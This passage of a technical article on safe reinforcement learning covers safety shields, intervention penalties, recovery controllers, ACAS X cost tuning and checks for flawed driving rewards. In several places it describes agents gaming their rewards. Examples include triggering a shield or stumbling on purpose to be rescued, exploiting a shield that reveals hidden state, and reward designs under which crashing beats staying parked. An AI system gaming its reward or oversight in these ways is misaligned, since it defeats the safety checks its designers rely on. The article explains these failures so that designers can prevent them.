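With α at 0.1 or 1, the agents flew best with the filter and could barely fly without it. They had experienced only the consequences of corrected actions, and the penalty was too small to make them stop proposing bad actions. With α at 10 or 100, the average return was practically the same with and without the filter.

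Every agent still violated the limits once the researchers removed the filter, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The return measures only the distance from the track, so it does not reflect these violations. The agents trained without a filter had the highest unfiltered returns because following the track closely means leaving the permitted area. At α = 10, the returns had a standard deviation of 50 without the filter and 14 with it.

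The lower return at α = 100 probably reflects excessive caution. PPO explores by adding random noise to its actions. If an agent aims exactly at the limit and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared correction is 0.005. This reduces the reward by 0.5 per step at α = 100, which is half the maximum, but by only 0.005 at α = 1. The larger penalty therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to stay away from the limit.

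A moderate penalty can still be useful when the filter stays in place, because it reduces chattering, in which the agent keeps pushing against a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it. The measure of how abruptly the motor commands changed fell from 9.4 at α = 0.1 to 7.5 at α = 1 and 3.8 at α = 10.

Training with the filter clearly beat adding it afterwards to an agent trained with no safety signal. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports the same result for its shields, and explains that an agent trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it. But the advantage over a well-chosen violation penalty was small. The best agent trained with the filter returned 214.1 and the best of the others 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14. In flights with a real Crazyflie, where the maximum was 375, the figures were 316.1 and 311.7. The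 stronger argument for the filter is that it almost eliminated violations during training. The few that remained came from limits that the researchers had softened so that the filter could always find a solution.

### Treating an intervention as the end of the episode

If the shield will not be available after training, the agent has to learn to do without interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposes a method for this called SAILR. If the agent's action would raise the estimated probability of failure by more than a threshold η compared with a backup policy, the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm treats the intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1.

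A penalty of 1 is enough because ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent also loses all later rewards, which can total up to 100 with γ = 0.99. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for this modified task never triggers an intervention if every state has at least one action the shield would accept. If a state has no such action, the agent might follow a high-reward route that ends there and take the penalty.

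With a step cost of 1 and no other reward, continuing forever has a value of −100, while triggering an intervention that ends the episode has a value of −1. The agent would then trigger the shield as early as possible, just as an unshielded agent may fail on purpose. A designer who uses step costs has to make the penalty for an intervention larger than what the agent could gain by stopping early.

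Wagener and colleagues also give bounds for a policy that training has left slightly short of the best. Let ε be its shortfall in the modified task, w the penalty for an intervention, and p the probability that some reference policy would trigger one. Compared with the reference policy, the trained policy running without the shield loses at most

(w + 1/(1 − γ)) · p + ε

in return. Its probability of failure exceeds that of the shielded policy by at most ε/w. Both probabilities are discounted, so later events count for less. For w = 1, Wagener and colleagues simplify the factor in front of p to 2/(1 − γ).

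The table applies these formulas with γ = 0.99, p = 1% and ε = 0.1.

| Penalty w | Greatest loss of return | Greatest increase in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 10 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1 percentage point |
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.1 percentage points |

The maximum return is 100, so a shortfall of 0.1 is a very good training result, yet with a penalty of 1 it allows ten extra failures in a hundred. A larger penalty greatly improves the safety bound and only slightly weakens the performance bound, but it may also make the task harder to learn and so increase ε.

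Even with exact risk estimates, the shielded policy can be less safe than the backup policy by up to η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a threshold η of 0.1 percentage points per action can add ten percentage points of risk over an episode.

The method's main drawback is that the agent never sees what follows an action the shield blocks, even if the best route includes that action. The term with p accounts for this. With p = 10%, the bound allows a loss of about 10 even after perfect training. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the methods it was compared with, and its final policies performed well without interventions.

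### Why a permanent filter need not reduce performance

If the filter stays in place, the agent doesn't have to learn to avoid interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the algorithm credits the proposed action with the resulting reward, without subtracting a penalty for the correction.

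They prove that the best policy in this filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The core of the argument is short. A policy that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged, so filtering cannot rule it out. And any policy run through the filter is safe, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that:

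- The filter changes an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.
- The filter, the transitions and the rewards do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- Every episode starts inside the safe set.
- The agent and the filter observe the full state.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks: driving to a goal between pillars and circling at speed inside a square wall. They first trained a backup policy to keep the car safe. One filter simulated the agent's action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action if the car could still stop safely. Another used a network's estimate of whether the car was safe. They compared the filtered agents with CPO and with an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at a violation.

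Across five training runs per task, the filter that simulated the car's motion allowed no violations. The network filter allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method. Agents with either filter earned returns at least as high as those from the comparison methods. On the circling task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher return, probably because a car that drives fast near a wall would otherwise spend much of its training crashing. Neither filter exactly matched the ideal one in the theorem, so the results show that approximate filters can work well, but they don't measure how much performance an overly strict filter would lose.

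The results of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fit the theorem. With the filter on, the return hardly differed between α = 0.1 and α = 10, so the penalty had little effect on final performance. But the theorem applies to an agent that has finished learning, and the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues suggests that a penalty can help during learning.

The theorem covers only fully observed tasks, but its core argument also holds in a POMDP if the filter acts on the same history as the agent. The filter still leaves a safe history-based policy unchanged, and any filtered policy is still safe. An agent with less memory than the filter can also benefit from the filtering. In the maze, no memoryless policy reaches the goal safely on its own, but one that always proposes south does so with the filter's help.

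The theorem's convergence result is harder to extend because it relies on learning algorithms that converge when the agent sees the full state, and agents with limited memory have no such general guarantee. The theorem also doesn't help in the tiger problem, where every useful policy carries some risk.

Since the theorem depends on a filter that intervenes no more than necessary, a designer may prefer to penalise the filter instead of the agent. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter with a penalty for changing the controller's action and a positive reward for leaving it almost unchanged. The filter then had an incentive to end episodes early to avoid further penalties, so they added a survival reward and a penalty for termination.

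### Rewards while a backup controller is in charge

An intervention may last dozens of time steps, for example when a recovery controller has to bring a walking robot back upright after it loses its balance. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) set the task reward to zero during recovery and add a single failure reward at the end if the robot falls anyway. The policy update skips the recovery steps because the agent did not choose those actions. The rewards from these steps still count in the return, so the agent learns that the action which triggered the recovery lowered it.

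An intervention can considerably reduce the agent's return even without an explicit penalty. Suppose ordinary walking earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so its value is 100. A 20-step recovery that earns no reward reduces this to 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82, which has the same effect as a correction penalty of about 18. Ending the episode with −1, as SAILR does, would have the same effect as a penalty of 101.

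If the agent receives a penalty at every step, giving it zero reward during recovery encourages it to trigger the shield. A robot that loses 1 per step would avoid a loss of about 18 by being rescued for 20 steps, and could learn to stumble on purpose. The designer should therefore keep applying the per-step penalty during recovery.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared their method with two common alternatives, one that credits recovery steps to the agent's own proposals and one that adds a fixed penalty of 1 to each recovery step. The table shows results for Ant, a simulated four-legged body whose recovery controller often fails, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

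| Treatment of recovery steps | Ant: final reward | Ant: training falls | Go1: training falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery controller | 259 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Credited to the agent | 76 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Credited to the agent, with a penalty | 70 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 | 830 |

The fixed penalty did not help on Ant and made results worse on Go1. But the choice of rewards explains only part of SafeExplorer's lead. The method also trains the agent to imitate the recovery controller's actions whenever a recovery succeeds. On Ant, versions without this selective imitation reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten. The fall counts also exclude falls during the recovery controller's training. When Daneshmand and colleagues included them, the reduction in falls compared with no recovery controller shrank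 to a factor of 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1.

When recovery was switched off after training, the Ant agents still earned a reward of 3,124 and fell far less often than agents trained without recovery. The Go1 agents earned less reward with recovery off than with it on. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery controller as a permanent part of the system.

### Choosing for a shield that stays or goes

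If the shield will stay in place after training, the designer can mask unsafe actions when there are few enough to list. Otherwise, the designer can replace unsafe actions or project them onto the safe set, and credit the resulting reward to the action the agent proposed. A penalty for corrections is optional in both cases. It may speed up learning and reduce chattering, and the designer can tune it by measuring the return with the shield active. If the agent has less memory than the shield, it is safer to leave the penalty out, because the agent would be penalised for blocks it cannot foresee.

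If the shield will later be removed, masking is a poor choice because the agent learns nothing about the actions it cannot propose. Replacing unsafe actions with safe ones and penalising the agent for each correction teaches it to avoid the unsafe actions without any failures. This penalty takes the place of the failure penalty, so it needs to be about as large.

Suppose a simulator's shield in the one-door tiger problem has access to the tiger's location. When the agent tries to open the tiger's door, the shield makes it listen instead. An agent that notices the correction can infer where the tiger is and open the other door on its next move. If w is the penalty for a correction, the agent's expected return is 9.5 − 0.5w if it tries a door without listening first and 8.85 − 0.15w if it listens once first. When w is below about 1.9, the agent therefore does best to try a door at once and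 rely on the shield to correct it. Once the shield is removed, an agent that does this meets the tiger half the time. With a correction penalty of 100, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other, which is also the best policy with a failure penalty of 100 and no shield.

Before removing a shield, the designer should run the agent without it in simulation and count failures, because the return can stay the same even when the agent fails, as it did with the drones. Phasing the shield out, as Carr and colleagues did in their grid tasks, can help the agent learn what it didn't learn from the penalty, but some failures will occur along the way. If even a few failures would be unacceptable, the designer has to keep the shield.

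## How are such rewards set and checked in practice?

Designers need to count failures separately from the reward, because an agent can break its limits without losing return, as the drones did. The engineers who built a collision-avoidance system for airliners counted failures from the start and used the counts to set the rewards. Researchers who train driving agents have often skipped this step. One review could evaluate nine published driving rewards, and seven of them gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked.

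### What an alert costs compared with a collision

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, instructs them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades. Its successor, ACAS X, instead uses a decision table that a computer optimised for a probabilistic model and a cost function. Costs are negative rewards, so minimising the expected cost maximises the expected return. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that both systems are now international standards.

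The first version of the cost function had two terms. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, define the cost of an encounter as

C + λA

where C is 1 if there is a near collision, A is 1 if the system alerts the pilots, and both are otherwise 0. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. If the system had only one chance to alert, it should do so when the alert lowers the probability of a near collision by more than λ. With λ = 0.01, that is one percentage point.

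Kochenderfer (2011) added costs for changing an alert after the pilots have received it.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Demanding a steeper climb or descent | 0.009 |
| Reversing the direction | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

The last entry is a small reward. The system is penalized for a first alert only once, so without this reward it would gain nothing by ending the alert after the danger had passed. A Flight Safety Foundation account (2014) still uses the same values for a near collision, an alert and the all-clear to illustrate ACAS X.

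In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.013 for staying silent and 0.020 for telling the pilot to climb. The system therefore advised a descent. The alert itself made up 0.010 of the 0.012. Silence was almost as good, probably because the system could still alert a second later.

The system's sensors are noisy, so it has to act on a belief. Solving the POMDP exactly is infeasible. Kochenderfer instead computes the expected cost J(s, a) of each action as if the system could see the true state s, and the system then picks the action with the lowest average

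Σₛ b(s) J(s, a)

This method, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, whatever the system does. In the one-door tiger problem, an agent using it would never accept a penalty for listening if it could wait without one, because the method assumes that the tiger's location will become known either way. The assumption does little harm in collision avoidance, where telling a pilot to climb hardly changes what the sensors reveal.

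Some odd behaviour comes from the model, and changing the penalties would not correct it. In Kochenderfer's simplest version, the system never starts an alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert at that point adds a penalty and cannot help, however large the penalty for a collision. Giving the model some chance of a faster response makes the system alert later into the encounter.

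### Choosing the alert cost by its effects

Kochenderfer describes the costs in the table as chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". The 2010 report had already suggested a better way to choose λ, since people find it hard to say how many alerts are as bad as a collision:

1. Compute the best policy for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate thousands of encounters with each policy, and record the rates of near collisions and alerts.
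3. Choose the λ that gives the fewest alerts at the required level of safety, or the fewest near collisions at an acceptable alert rate.

Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that no other policy with the same alert rate as one of these optimal policies has fewer near collisions. The sweep therefore shows the best available trade-offs, to the extent that the model is accurate and the computation precise.

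Kochenderfer tested the costs in simulated encounters based on nine months of radar data. Aircraft in these encounters moved differently from those in the model used for optimisation. The "robust" versions in the table assume the worst of three models of how erratically aircraft move.

| System | Alert cost | Near collisions per million encounters | Alerts per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
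| TCAS | – | 11,300 | 929,000 |
| Optimised | 0.01 | 875 | 932,000 |
| Optimised, robust | 0.01 | 295 | 963,000 |
| Optimised, robust | 0.10 | 2,900 | 831,000 |

Raising the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.10 avoided 132,000 alerts but added 2,605 near collisions, or one for every 51 alerts avoided. This is plausible because 51 lies between the number of alerts equal to one near collision at the lower cost (100) and at the higher cost (10). Even with the higher alert cost, the system had about a quarter as many near collisions as TCAS and about 10% fewer alerts.

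The ratio of 100 to 1 is hard to defend as a judgement about harm, even though most near collisions are misses. It is justified because it produces acceptable rates of both events. A designer who used it in a task with different dynamics and sensors would have no reason to expect acceptable rates there.

### Nine rounds of tuning

An overall rate can improve while the rate in one kind of situation gets worse. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that an early ACAS X issued 56% fewer alerts than TCAS when aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer when they passed 1,000 feet apart. But it issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third, when aircraft approached parallel runways. The optimisation model did not include such approaches.

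*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning that produced nine versions of ACAS X. After each version, the team compared ACAS X with TCAS on collision risk, alert rates and likely pilot acceptance of the alerts. They then ranked the shortcomings and looked for the cost terms responsible.

The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, which disrupts a flight more than advice to level off or keep the current course. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one. By the ninth version, climb and descend alerts were 28% below the TCAS level. Total alerts were 50% below it according to the results section, but 59% according to the abstract.

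ACAS X also reduced near collisions to 1.48% of the number that would have occurred with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. The team separately counted near collisions that happened only because the system intervened, which a single safety figure would not show. These fell from 1.62% with TCAS to 0.81% with ACAS X.

The evidence on alerts is weaker than the evidence on collisions. To compare alerts, the team replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Such recordings are unlikely to include situations where ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not, so the comparison favours ACAS X.

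### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail, asking the authors for missing information, and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

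| What to look for | Result or example in driving |
|---|---|
| Extra rewards that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| A worse trajectory with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance for risk | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Loopholes that the agent learns to use | One racing agent kept to the track centre at the cost of a better line |
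| Missing outcomes | Rewarding progress but ignoring passenger comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of the 10 publications examined in detail |

The second check requires no training. The designer writes down a few trajectories whose ranking is obvious and adds up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues used three: a drive that ends in a crash halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that arrives. The table gives their results for five of the rewards, without discounting.

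| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving in a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first three, the rewards for driving far outweigh the penalty for crashing. The roundabout reward has a collision penalty of 10, which the car earns back in about 0.2 seconds at its best speed. CARLA gives 1 point per metre and subtracts only 0.00002 if the car is completely destroyed.

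The crash return in the last row corrects the paper's printed value of −515.71. The paper's own formula, with a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) at a speed of v = 1.35 metres per second, gives about −2,342. The corrected value fits the result Knox and colleagues derive from the crash return, so the misprint did not affect their conclusion.

Their warning about tuning applies less to ACAS X, even though its designers revised the costs nine times. The danger is that a reward tuned on a learning agent may compensate for weaknesses of one algorithm or for a short training run, and then fail with another. The ACAS X solver finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever costs it receives, so unwanted behaviour suggests a fault in the costs or the model. The team also judged each version by measures other than the total cost.

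*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent closer to the case that worries Knox and colleagues. The agent's designers tested a range of reward weights and monitored three success criteria. For following a route while avoiding other aircraft, they settled on weights of 1.0 for staying near the centreline, 0.3 for not issuing commands too often, 2.0 for keeping aircraft apart and 1.0 for success at the end. The success criteria are a sensible measure, but the agent also received a bonus for meeting them. A failure that neither the criteria nor the other rewards covered could therefore go unnoticed.

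### From a crash penalty to a crash rate

A reward can rank the three trajectories correctly and still give driving a higher expected return than staying parked when the agent crashes far too often. To check for this, the designer calculates the crash rate at which the two options have the same expected return. Below that rate, driving has the higher expected return.

The intersection reward, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, is −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. The time limit is 20 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres. The calculation has four steps:

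1. **Add up the returns.** A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Staying parked for 100 steps returns −1.
2. **Find the break-even probability of success p.** Solving 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1 gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in 16% of its attempts.
3. **Convert it to a distance.** At this probability there are 0.835/0.165 = 5.06 successful crossings for each crash. The crash itself adds half a crossing, so the car covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per collision.
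4. **Compare the distance with human driving.** The most cautious of the nine rewards breaks even at about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash 2,000 times less often than that, or about once in 2,000 km. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of that age crash about once in 75,000 km.

By this measure, the intersection reward allows about 18,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as a drunk teenage driver causes. Intersections are more dangerous than the average stretch of road, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

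Running the calculation backwards shows what penalty a given crash rate would require.

| Crash penalty | Crashes tolerated per attempt | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 11 km |
| 10,000 | 0.018% | 111 km |
| 180,000 | 0.001% | 2,000 km |
| 6,750,000 | 0.00003% | 75,000 km |

The tolerated crash rate also depends on the other rewards. Isele and colleagues set a longer time limit of 60 seconds when obstacles blocked the car's view. Staying parked then returns −3 instead of −1, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the tolerated crash rate rises from 16.5% to 35%. The reward therefore tolerates more crashes when the car can see less. The longer limit was probably meant to give the car time to look, but because each step is penalized, it also increases the penalty for staying parked.

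The break-even rate only compares driving with not driving, but an agent that has decided to cross must also choose how carefully to do it. Under the intersection reward, one percentage point of crash risk lowers the expected return by 0.109, the same as 11 steps of delay, so the agent would accept that extra risk to save just over two seconds. A designer should also calculate this trade-off between crash risk and delay, since it determines how long the car will wait for a better view.

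A realistic crash penalty can stop an untrained agent from practising, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. The designer then judges the finished agent by the final penalty. If the required penalty is too large for the algorithm to learn from, a constraint on the crash rate can replace it.

The penalty could also be based on an outside estimate of harm. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so the penalty for a one-in-a-million risk of death would be $11.60. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained this way, and some outcomes, such as a passenger's fear, are hard to price.

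### Telling a bad reward from failed training

When a trained agent crashes or refuses to move, the designer needs to know whether to change the reward or the training. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory in which the agent behaved badly, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the bad version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the agent has probably failed to learn the higher-scoring behaviour, like the agent of Carr and colleagues that hid in a corner. In tasks with randomness or hidden state, the comparison has to use average returns over many runs, since a reckless move can turn out well in a single run.

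The designer should make this comparison with the original reward, even if the agent trained on a shaped one. Most of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail came from publications that did not report any returns, so readers cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor optimisation.

Varying the penalty helps separate the two causes. The designer can train agents with penalties of, say, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and plot the failure rate against the completion rate, as the ACAS X team did with near collisions and alerts. If a larger penalty lowers both rates, the agent is probably giving up on the task. If neither rate changes, the agent may be unable to recognise the danger from its observations, or it may have no way to avoid the failure in the model, as in the last five seconds before a collision.

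Completed trips need to be counted separately because policies with the same average reward can complete different numbers of trips. Suppose a taxi earns a reward in proportion to the distance covered. One policy always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and declines the rest. Both earn the same reward on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a taxi that follows the second policy.

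Interventions also need to be counted separately from failures. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both collisions and disengagements, in which the car's autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions, which makes the car look safer if only collisions are counted, but adds disengagements. Similarly, an agent with a shield may have a failure rate of zero even though the shield corrects it at every second step.

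Confirming a low failure rate also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more than once in 2,000 km, a designer needs about 6,000 km of driving without a crash. For the 20-metre intersection, that is about 300,000 crossings, and they have to resemble those the car will make in use.
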